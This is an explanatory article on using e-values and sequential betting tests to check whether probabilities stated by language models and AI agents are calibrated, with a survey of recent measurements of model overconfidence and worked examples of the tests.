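# Testing whether AI models' stated probabilities are calibrated with e-values, and what dependence between an agent's tasks does to the test

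## Calibration, e-values and testing while the data arrive

Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Meteorologists have worked with the idea for decades, and it applies equally to a language model whose text contains a phrase like "90% sure". The obvious test is to collect cases and count how often the model is right. This is harder when results arrive one at a time and the tester may stop as soon as the answer seems clear. E-values, a form of statistical evidence built from bets, address this problem. How well they work for AI agents (models that act over many steps, often on related tasks) depends on how the outcomes of those tasks are related.

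### What it means for a stated probability to be right

A stated probability p is the number a model gives for the chance that its answer is right, its task will succeed or an event will happen. The outcome Y is 1 if that happens and 0 if not. Marginal calibration holds when a fraction p of all cases given the probability p have Y = 1. Dawid's example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* is a forecaster who gives some events a probability of 30 percent and is well calibrated if 30 percent of them occur in the long run.

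If a calibrated model gives ten answers, each with a stated probability of 90%, we expect nine to be right on average, but the count varies by chance. If each answer really has a 90% chance of being right and the answers are independent, all ten are right about 35% of the time, exactly nine about 39%, and seven or fewer about 7%. Seven right answers out of ten are therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration.

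Calibration is also a weak requirement. If a model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and states "70%" for every answer, its probabilities are calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. In *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) call calibration a minimal requirement and distinguish it from sharpness, which is higher the closer the probabilities are to 0 or 1. A test of calibration alone does not show which of two forecasters is better.

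Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration in machine learning. To compute it, we sort the cases into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the fraction of outcomes equal to 1, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. The result describes a sample, depends on the choice of bins, and gives no guarantee about false alarms.

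The choice of bins can also change the result of a significance test. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which medical researchers have used since the 1980s, compares observed and expected counts in each bin. A small p-value is evidence against calibration. In *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2023) applied the test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For a single prediction method, they got p-values from 0 to 0.91, depending on which natural-looking binning they used. A researcher could therefore pick bins that give the result they want.

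### Why repeated looks spoil an ordinary test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim under test. Here the claim is that the stated probabilities are calibrated, in a sense the tester has to name. The usual tool is the p-value, a number that the tester computes from the data and that, if the null hypothesis is true, comes out at α or below with probability at most α. The level α is the highest tolerated chance of a false alarm, meaning the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Rejecting at 5% or below thus gives a false alarm at most one time in twenty. (The letter p does two jobs in this subject. On its own, below, it always means a stated probability.)

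That guarantee holds only for one look at the data, at a sample size that does not depend on the data. Arnold and colleagues describe a weather forecaster who has updated a prediction model and plans to check it after a year of daily forecasts. Halfway through, she notices a strong bias. If she tests immediately, her p-value is invalid, because what she saw determined when she tested. If she waits until the end of the year, the bias may change direction in the second half and cancel out over the full year, so she would miss it.

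Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference between two equally good treatments when investigators test at the 5% level at evenly spaced points in a trial. The chance is 14% after 5 tests, 19% after 10, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is certain, because random variation eventually pushes the measured difference past the fixed 5% cutoff.

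Researchers often check their results while the data are still arriving. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, 33 had run some interim analysis, and 22 of the 38 for which this was reported had no stopping rule. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

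A stricter cutoff fixes this if the tester decides in advance how many times to look at the results. For ten looks, Pocock sets the cutoff at 1.06% per look instead of 5%, and the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives McPherson's figure as 1.07%. But someone who monitors a deployed model and reads each result as it arrives doesn't know in advance how many looks there will be.

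A p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop, even if nobody recorded the plan. In an example from *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024), a scientist receives a record of eight coin tosses, all heads except the third, and wants to know whether the coin favours heads. The p-value is 0.035 if the plan was to toss eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row. Without knowing the plan, the scientist cannot tell which to report.

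### E-values

An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values count against the null hypothesis, because a nonnegative quantity that averages at most 1 can rarely reach 50.

Markov's inequality says how often. Let E be the e-value, and look at the event that E reaches 1/α or more. Score that event 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The score never exceeds α times E: when the event happens, αE is at least 1, and when it does not, the score is 0 while αE is still not negative. Averaging keeps the order. The average score is just the probability of the event, so

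Pr(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α × (expected value of E) ≤ α.

E is at least 1/α exactly when 1/E is at most α, so 1/E satisfies the definition of a p-value. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject at 5%, and an e-value of 100 at 1%.

The conversion loses evidence. The reverse conversion is generally invalid, because one over a p-value can have an infinite expected value and so fail to be an e-value. Ramdas and Wang compare the two measures for a normally distributed test statistic. The two-sided p-value falls to 0.01 at about 2.58 standard deviations, while the e-value they chose reaches 100, which converts to a p-value of 0.01, only at about 3.27. A tester who will look at the data exactly once, and can be held to that, may well be better off with the p-value.

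Ramdas and colleagues explain the definition as a betting game between Forecaster, who announces probabilities, and Skeptic, who doubts them. Before the result is known, Skeptic picks a ticket that costs 1 and pays E. If Forecaster's probabilities are right, the ticket pays at most 1 on average, so Forecaster should be content to sell it. If Skeptic nevertheless turns 1 into 20, either the probabilities are wrong or Skeptic had the kind of luck that comes at most one time in twenty. Ramdas and Wang liken a p-value to the payout on the best bet Skeptic could have picked with hindsight, which is why p-values tend to look more impressive than e-values from the same data.

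### Letting the bets run on

Now let the bets follow one another. Before each outcome Skeptic has a past record: everything revealed so far that Skeptic may use to choose the next bet or to stop. (Statisticians call it a filtration.) Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and puts all of it into each new ticket. The tickets multiply the capital by E₁, then E₂, and so on, and each factor must have an expected value of at most 1 given the past record at that point. After t rounds the capital is the product

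Mₜ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eₜ.

This product is again an e-value. At the start of round t the capital Mₜ₋₁ is a number Skeptic already knows, so it comes out of the average as a constant:

expected Mₜ given the past record = Mₜ₋₁ × (expected Eₜ given the past record) ≤ Mₜ₋₁.

Skeptic's capital does not grow on average in any round. It began at 1, so its expected value is at most 1 after any number of rounds. The rounds need not be independent, as long as each ticket is fairly priced or overpriced given what came before. Because the capital is multiplied by a factor in each round, a single factor of 0 leaves it at 0 however strong the later evidence is, so sensible strategies keep part of the capital out of each bet.

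Choosing when to stop does not help Skeptic either. Stopping on the basis of the past record is equivalent to betting nothing from then on, which Skeptic was always allowed to do. The expected capital is therefore at most 1 under any such stopping rule. A running e-value with this property is called an e-process.

Ville's inequality follows from applying Markov's inequality to the capital under the rule "stop the first time the capital reaches 1/α". If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. The bound covers all looks together, including unplanned ones, so the tester can check the capital after every outcome and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches the threshold.

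In the example of the eight coin tosses, suppose Skeptic decided beforehand to bet as though heads had a 75% chance. Each head then multiplies the capital by 1.5, and each tail halves it. After seven heads and one tail the capital is about 8.5, whatever plan the person tossing the coin had. This is below 20, so the test does not reject at 5%, although one of the two p-values would have. But Skeptic can ask for more tosses, and three more heads would raise the capital to about 29.

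Ville's inequality does not protect against doctored data. As Ramdas and Wang point out, if someone removes the first few tails or reports only the best of several batches, the e-value fails, as does every other method that relies only on the reported data.

The true false-alarm rate is usually somewhat below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) accounts for the difference when the test has a last possible round. Some of the expected capital may be lost because the bets lose money on average even when the stated probabilities are calibrated. Some also belongs to runs that reach the last round without ever crossing the threshold of 1/α. And because the capital changes in discrete steps, it often jumps past 1/α instead of landing on it, which also makes crossings rarer than the bound allows. A tester who knows the horizon could in principle use a lower threshold,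 but 1/α works without a known horizon, which is the main reason to use it for monitoring.

To test stated probabilities by betting, the tester needs a null hypothesis that determines which bets are fair given the past record, but marginal calibration concerns only the whole collection of cases, regardless of their order. Sequential calibration requires each stated probability to equal the chance of its outcome given the past record and that stated probability. Henzi and colleagues show that the same product of bets tests marginal calibration when the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and sequential calibration when they come in sequence and may depend on each other.

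### Where the ideas came from

The mathematics behind e-values is much older than the name. In 1939, Jean Ville introduced a gambler's capital process as a tool of probability theory, calling it a "martingale", and proved what is now known as Ville's inequality. Ville wanted to expose basic flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to develop statistical tests.

Abraham Wald brought sequential testing into statistics in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running product. Each observation multiplies it by the observation's probability under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and the test stops when the product crosses an upper or a lower threshold. In simulations by Ramdas and Wang, Wald's test had to tell a fair coin from one with a 60% chance of heads, with error rates of 5% in both directions. It needed about 138 tosses on average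 when the coin was fair and 139 when it was not, while the best test with a fixed sample size needs 280. The product in Wald's test is an e-process, so Ville's inequality holds for it under any stopping rule, but Wald designed a single rule and committed to it. From the late 1960s, Herbert Robbins developed tests that can continue with no planned end.

In 1982, Dawid approached calibration from Bayesian philosophy and proved that a coherent Bayesian (someone whose probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability) expects to be well calibrated. Dawid thought this damaged the theory of coherence. A forecaster can turn out to be badly calibrated, and a theory in which every coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated leaves little room for discovering this.

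Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games in two books, published in 2001 and 2019, and the game of Forecaster and Skeptic comes from that work. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups independently posted papers that used different names for much the same techniques. Five of the researchers involved, including Shafer and Vovk, agreed on the term "e-value" in a video call in 2020.

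Researchers applied e-values to forecasts almost immediately. Arnold and colleagues built them for weather forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as a range of temperatures, and Henzi and colleagues built them for forecasts of yes-or-no events, which include a model's "90% sure". *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses a deployed classifier as its example of online monitoring, where the null hypothesis is that the classifier's predictions are calibrated and an e-process tracks the evidence against it.

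## What language models and agents say about their own chances

Unlike a classifier, which outputs a probability every time it runs, a language model outputs text. To test its calibration, the tester has to ask for a probability p, decide what the probability refers to and extract it from the reply. Each of these steps can change the test's result.

### Asking for a number

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for it in the prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models four-option questions and asked for an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the answer was correct. They told the models that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess. Other researchers ask in a second call, after the model has answered. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than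 Correctness* (2026) tells the model to output only the number.

A language model also internally assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. But several commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, as Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. It is also unclear which token's probability would measure an agent's confidence after it has spent fifteen minutes editing code. A user who reads "95%" in a reply will act on that number whatever the token probabilities were, so the stated probability is the one that needs testing.

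In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues found that several chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Both papers studied models that are now several generations old.

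The tester also has to specify what a stated probability refers to, because the same model can err in opposite directions on two related questions. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran an agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it had up to 50 steps to finish a chore. At every step the agent gave its confidence in the current action and its probability of finishing the chore. Over steps 41 to 50, its confidence in the current action was on average 31 percentage points too low, while its probability of finishing the chore was on average 42 points too high.

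Some forecasts are about a score rather than a yes-or-no outcome. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model reads the log of its own run and forecasts its hidden score as a median and an 80% interval. Every model's forecasts are too high on average, by 13 to 40 points. Although the median is not a stated probability, the interval implies an 80% chance that the score falls inside it.

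### Confidence in answers

Most of the recent measurements show overconfidence, but its size varies widely between models. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, gave eight models 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that combines text and images. All eight were overconfident on average. The gap between mean stated probability and accuracy ranged from 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 59.6 points for the most overconfident model. Accuracy ranged from 27.2% to 63.5%. On 8,000 text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 was again the best calibrated, and several other models were strongly overconfident.

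*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found a similar contrast between two newer models. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 or more. Its mean confidence in those answers was 98.5, which implies about two wrong answers, but 21 were wrong. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same condition and mildly overconfident in the audit's "buried" condition.

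Models can also be underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On that quarter, the stronger models tended to state 25%, the rate for random guessing, but they were right far more often. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, but its expected calibration error was only 0.069, compared with 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was very overconfident. A test for overconfidence alone would not flag Claude Opus 4.6 on these 200 questions.

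Overconfidence also shows up in research mathematics. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to give its probability for each. The model then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers dropped eight conjectures that were already solved when the model gave its probabilities and five that were badly formulated. The stated probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found only nine.

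If the model's probabilities were calibrated, it would solve 60% of the problems to which it gave 60%, even after discarding every problem below 50%, so the fact that it chose its own problems does not explain the result. Because of that selection, though, the result does not show how the model behaves at lower probabilities. Its stated probabilities did carry some information, since it solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75% and only 5 of the other 70.

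Khaitan and colleagues calculate that, if the outcomes were independent, a calibrated model would solve nine or fewer problems with probability 1.1 × 10⁻²⁴. They add that the problems were not fully independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Overconfidence this large would still be evident with a good deal of dependence, but the exact figure is unreliable.

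### Agents before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to existing software. A second agent, which used the same model but could not run the tests, estimated the first agent's probability of success. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the code. During the attempt, it saw the work so far at three points, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a final variant, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

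The table gives the share of tasks each model solved and the mean stated probability of success, both in percent.

| Model | Solved | Before | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After | After bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

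Seventeen of the eighteen averages are too high. The exception is Claude Opus 4.5's average three quarters of the way through, which is 17% against a true rate of 27%. On the same 100 tasks, Claude would seem underconfident if tested at that point but badly overconfident if tested once the patch was finished, so the tester has to choose the moment in advance. The tester also has to be clear about whose probabilities these are, because the agent that wrote the patch never gave a probability.

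The drop in confidence during a run carried little information about the outcome, because confidence fell by about as much on tasks that ended in success as on tasks that ended in failure. The bug hunt improved calibration, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it did so by lowering the estimates almost equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points). The reviewer became less overconfident but no better at telling good patches from bad ones.

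Lin and colleagues tracked agents' stated probability of success throughout each run in four setups. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions that require looking up several articles. It succeeded on 71.7% of them and was overconfident at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in the runs and 61 points late, although the late figure is based on only 13 statements. The other three setups used smaller open models. Some of these began underconfident, but in every setup overconfidence grew towards the end. In ALFWorld, this happened partly because successful runs finish early, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failures, and the agents did not lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect this. Averaging over all steps can hide late overconfidence, because early underconfidence offsets it.

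### Round numbers and certainties

Models asked to state their confidence from 0 to 100 use few of the available values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for their confidence on about 3,100 questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 distinct values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct values on a sentiment-classification dataset and stated 95% more than half the time.

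Training does not easily remove this bunching. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three small open models that reason at length before answering. The stated confidences bunched at high values even when the answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% fell below 50%. Training one of the models with a reward for calibration reduced its calibration error, but its stated confidences became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model outputs it, so it hardly adjusts a value such as 30%, which the model almost never states.

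Bunching lets a tester avoid bins, since hundreds of cases may have a stated probability of exactly 95%. But coarse numbers also force the tester to choose between the senses of calibration. Suppose a model is right on 92% of history questions and 98% of arithmetic questions, sees equally many of both, and always states 95%. The model is marginally calibrated, but it is not sequentially calibrated if the past record includes the topic of the next question, because a bettor can then bet on failure for history and on success for arithmetic. The tester should decide before the test starts whether such a fault deserves an alarm.

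Statements of 100% are a harder problem. In Dai and Wang's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. Taken literally, a stated 100% is refuted by a single error, and at that error rate we would expect one in about five such statements. A test for subtler miscalibration needs a bet designed to handle 0% and 100%. Some researchers limit the problem in the prompt. Choi and colleagues, for example, asked for an integer from 1 to 100, which rules out 0% but not 100%.

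### Numbers that change or go missing

The same model may give a different number if asked again, because its output usually involves random sampling. This variation is poorly documented. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran their questions three times but report the spread only for overall scores, not for single answers. The standard deviation of the expected calibration error across runs was between 0.002 and 0.027, depending on the model. Merdjanovska and colleagues provide indirect evidence that single answers vary. With one statement per case, a model's five most common values covered 92% of cases on average. When they averaged four statements per case, that share dropped to 45%, so the four must sometimes have differed.

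A betting test remains valid despite this variation if the tester decides in advance which stated probability to use. The tester may also use the average of several, but the result then applies to the average, not to the single number a user would see. Choosing among the stated probabilities after seeing the outcome would invalidate the test.

Sometimes the reply contains no usable number. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) this happened in 27% of the requests for a confidence from 0 to 100. Many researchers fill the gap with a default, and they choose very different ones:

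- *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) substitutes 0.5 when an agent's number is missing or malformed.
- *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which collects a confidence for every answer option, does the same for each option the model leaves out.
- *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) substitutes 0, which affects up to 5.9% of the questions for one training method.
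- ffrench-Constant and colleagues substitute 25% together with a randomly chosen answer.

A default can create miscalibration that the model never showed. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and states 80% whenever it gives a number, but omits the number in one reply out of ten. Filling the gaps with 0.5 produces a group of cases at "50%" of which 80% succeed. Given enough data, a good test will reject calibration solely because of how the program that reads the replies filled those gaps. The 25% default instead dilutes any miscalibration in the other cases, because a random answer to a four-option question has a 25% chance of being right and the filled-in cases are therefore calibrated by construction.

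It is safer to leave a missing probability as missing. If a reply has no number, *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asks once more and then records the value as missing. It also checks whether its conclusion still holds when every missing value is replaced by the number least favourable to that conclusion. In a betting test, the tester can stake nothing on a case without a number, which leaves the capital unchanged. This is legitimate if the tester fixed the rule for reading replies before the outcomes arrived. The verdict then covers only the replies that contained a number, and these may not be typical. Some numbers are missing because the model runs out of tokens before finishing, which probably happens more often on hard questions. For a similar reason, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) excludes a set of replies from its averages if fewer than 80% of them contain a readable confidence.

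### Fixed samples and the missing sequential test

The researchers collected all their samples before analysing them. The usual summary is expected calibration error, often with ten bins. Many researchers add bootstrap intervals, which they compute by redrawing the sample many times with replacement to see how much a result varies. Kaddour and colleagues bootstrap their measure of how well the stated probabilities separate successes from failures. Lin and colleagues redraw complete runs, or all the runs of one game together, because the steps of a run share an outcome and repeated runs of a game share its difficulty.

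Expected calibration error is hard to interpret as evidence because chance alone makes it positive. If a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on 100 independent questions, the gap between 90% and its actual score still averages about 2.4 percentage points. The measure takes absolute values, so these gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling, and they are larger when bins contain fewer statements. To account for this, Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same number of statements at each step as their real agent. The simulated forecaster's worst step typically had 2.2 times the error of the pooled data. For four of the five forecasting methods they compared, the ratio in the real data was within the range that chance could produce.

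A larger sample reduces this bias, but the bootstrap intervals in these studies are valid, at best, for a single planned analysis of the data.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an e-process test of the probabilities that language models state in words. Arnold and colleagues used e-values to test the calibration of weather forecasts, and *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) does the same for inflation forecasts. Other papers apply betting tests and e-processes to language models, but for other purposes. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses them to decide about updates to a model, and *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses them to stop a model's reasoning early. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) builds an e-process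 from a checking program's scores to determine when a system may release its output. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) bets against candidate values of a single unknown quantity, which is closer to measuring a model's performance than to checking each probability it states.

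## How a bet against each stated probability becomes a test

The bet that Henzi and colleagues built for yes-or-no forecasts uses only the probability p and the outcome Y, so it works equally well when p comes from the text of a model's reply.

### One round

The model states p. The tester then chooses a number q between 0 and 1, and after that the outcome Y arrives. The choice of q may depend on p and on the past record, but not on Y. The tester multiplies the capital by

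- q/p if Y = 1,
- (1 − q)/(1 − p) if Y = 0.

We can read q as the tester's own probability for the same event. A tester who thinks the model is overconfident picks q below p, so the capital grows after a failure and shrinks after a success.

If the model is calibrated, the outcome is 1 with probability p, and the expected factor is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

This holds for every q, so the factor is an e-value whatever the tester believes. If the true chance is some other number π, the expected factor is

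1 + (π − p)(q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which exceeds 1 exactly when q and π lie on the same side of p. The tester doesn't need to know π to have an edge, only whether p is too high or too low.

The same bet has a second form, which makes the proofs shorter:

1 + λ(p − Y), with λ between −1/p and 1/(1 − p).

The stake λ is positive for a bet on failure, negative for a bet on success, and zero for no bet. The limits on λ keep the factor from going below zero. Setting λ = (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) turns this form into the first one. For example, if p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, then λ is 1.11, and the factor is 1 − 0.111 = 0.889 after a success and 1 + 1 = 2 after a failure.

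Every bet worth considering in a single round has essentially this form. Suppose a ticket pays a after a success and b after a failure, and its expected payment under calibration is exactly 1, so that pa + (1 − p)b = 1. Setting q = pa gives a = q/p and b = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is the bet above. A ticket with an expected payment below 1 is a worse version of one of these.

The factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability the tester gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the model gave it. The logarithm of the capital is therefore the tester's lead over the model in total logarithmic score. This standard measure of forecast quality adds up the logarithm of the probability given to each actual outcome. To reject at 5%, the tester needs a lead of at least log 20, or about 3.0. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to check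 corrections to a classifier.

### From one round to a running test

Number the rounds and write Mₜ for the capital after round t:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(pₜ − Yₜ)).

When the tester places the bet in round t, the numbers Mₜ₋₁, pₜ and λₜ are all known, and only Yₜ is uncertain. Under sequential calibration the expected value of Yₜ, given the past record and pₜ, is pₜ. So

expected Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(pₜ − pₜ)) = Mₜ₋₁.

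If the stated probabilities are calibrated, the tester's capital is a martingale, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. It starts at 1 and never goes negative, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore reject calibration the first time the capital reaches 1/α.

The rounds need not be independent, as with any product of fair bets. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, and the stated probabilities may change from round to round. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026) give the same argument in *Bet on Features* for forecasts of a level that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. Their Y is 1 when the outcome stays below that level. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* also multiplies its bets in order, but it tests whole distributions by transforming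 the outcomes.

Suppose a model states 90% for every task and the tester always bets q = 0.8. After k failures in 20 tasks, the capital is 2ᵏ × 0.889²⁰⁻ᵏ. A calibrated model fails twice on average, and two failures leave a capital of 0.48. The test rejects at the 5% level with seven failures, which give 27.7, but not with six, which give 12.3.

If a tester commits to a single look after exactly 20 independent tasks, five failures are enough to reject calibration, because a calibrated model has only a 4.3% chance of failing five or more times. With five failures in 20 tasks, the betting test has a capital of 5.5. It needs two more failures to reject calibration because it allows the tester to look after every task.

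In return, the betting test can finish early. If the first five tasks all fail, the capital reaches 32 and the test rejects at that point. Fifteen successes in a row would then reduce the capital to 5.5, but the rejection would stand.

### Choosing q

Any rule for choosing q keeps the false-alarm guarantee if it uses only p and the past record, but with a bad rule the test needs more outcomes to detect miscalibration.

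The simplest rule is a fixed shift, such as q = p − 0.1, but it can make a bet too large even when the bet is on the right side. Suppose a model states 90% and is right 86% of the time. With q = 0.8, the expected factor is 1.04, so the capital grows on average. That average depends on a few runs with unusually many failures, and in a typical run of 100 tasks, with 14 failures, the capital ends at 0.65. With q = 0.86, the same run ends at 2.2. Long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the factor. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses bets of this kind to compare two forecasters and derives the stake that maximizes this expected logarithm. Here, that stake sets q equal to the true chance.

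A fixed shift in percentage points also produces very different bets at different values of p. Lowering p by ten points multiplies the capital by 1.25 after a failure at 60%, but by 11 at 99%. Shifting the odds gives steadier bets. If the tester halves the model's odds p/(1 − p), then 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 82% (4.5 to 1). Whatever p is, a failure then at most doubles the capital and a success at most halves it.

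A tester who doesn't know how large the error is can split the capital among several accounts, each with its own q, and add up the balances. The total is a martingale because each account is one. Ramdas and colleagues trace this method of mixtures to Ville, Wald and Robbins. They warn that the tester must fix each account's starting share without looking at the results. The table shows the capital after 20 tasks with a stated probability of 90%, for four fixed values of q and an equal split among them.

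| Failures in 20 | q = 0.85 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.0006 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 5.1 | 12.3 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 10.8 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 27.7 | 83.4 | 37.5 | 39.2 |

With q = 0.7, six failures are enough to reject. A tester can't choose q after seeing the outcomes, but the split always holds at least a quarter of what betting all the capital on the best of the four values would have produced. The split is equivalent to a single bet whose q is the average of the four, weighted by the capital in each account. As outcomes arrive, the share of capital grows in the accounts whose q has fit them best.

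A third approach is to learn the correction from the record. Language models tend to state only a couple of dozen distinct values, so the tester can keep a separate tally for each one. The rule below initially assumes the model is right, then moves q towards the observed success rate. A larger m makes q move more slowly.

```
capital ← 1
for every possible stated value v:
    n[v] ← 0                         # cases so far with this value
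    s[v] ← 0                         # successes among them

for each task, in order:
    read p from the reply
    if there is no usable number: go to the next task
    q ← (m × p + s[p]) / (m + n[p])  # uses earlier outcomes only
    wait for the outcome Y
    if Y = 1: capital ← capital × q / p
    if Y = 0: capital ← capital × (1 − q) / (1 − p)
    n[p] ← n[p] + 1
    s[p] ← s[p] + Y
    if capital ≥ 1/α: reject calibration and stop
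```

This version assumes that p is never exactly 0 or 1. With m = 10 and a stated probability of 90%, the first q is 0.9, so the tester bets nothing. If the first task fails, the next q is 9/11, or about 0.82, and a second failure would multiply the capital by 1.82. After 20 tasks with seven failures, the capital is 10.3, compared with 27.7 for a tester who guessed q = 0.8 from the start. With eight failures, the tester who learns q has 35.4. In this example, learning q therefore takes about one more failure to reach a similar capital, but the same rule would also catch a model that is underconfident, or one that is overconfident at 90% and underconfident at 60%.

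Without the constant m, q would be exactly 1 after three straight successes, and a single failure would then reduce the capital to zero for good. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise smoothing the estimate slightly, as m does. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) also suggests capping the stake by keeping λ within one half or three quarters of its limit. With a cap of one half, no single outcome can reduce the capital by more than half.

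The tally misses errors that cancel out across topics. The model in the earlier example always states 95% but does slightly worse than that on history and slightly better on arithmetic. Its overall success rate matches its statements, so the tally for 95% settles near 0.95 and the tester stops betting. A tester who sees the topic can do better. In *Bet on Features*, the stake is a weighted sum of facts known before the outcome, and an online learning algorithm adjusts the weights after each round. Antonov and colleagues limit the weights so that no factor falls below one half.

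They also prove that a tester whose information does not reveal the fault keeps the false-alarm guarantee but has no systematic gain. They checked the forecasting model Chronos-2 on sales from 1,115 shops. Testers given information about promotions or Saturdays rejected far more often than a tester without such information. Adding facts does not always help, because each extra weight takes data to learn. One alternative is to give each fact its own tester and average their capitals.

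### Isotonic regression

A separate tally for each stated probability works badly when a model states many different probabilities, each only rarely. Ten cases at 85% are also evidence about the success rate at 86%, but separate tallies don't use it. Henzi and colleagues pool such cases with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from stated probability to success rate, requiring only that the curve never goes down.

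The algorithm fits the curve by merging groups of tasks. Suppose a model has so far been right on 8 of the 10 tasks where it stated 70%, 7 of 10 at 80% and 9 of 10 at 90%. Its success rate is lower at 80% than at 70%, which violates the condition, so the algorithm merges those two groups into one with 15 successes in 20, or 75%. The fitted curve is then 75% for stated probabilities of 70% and 80%, and 90% for 90%. The data determine the groups, so nobody has to choose bins.

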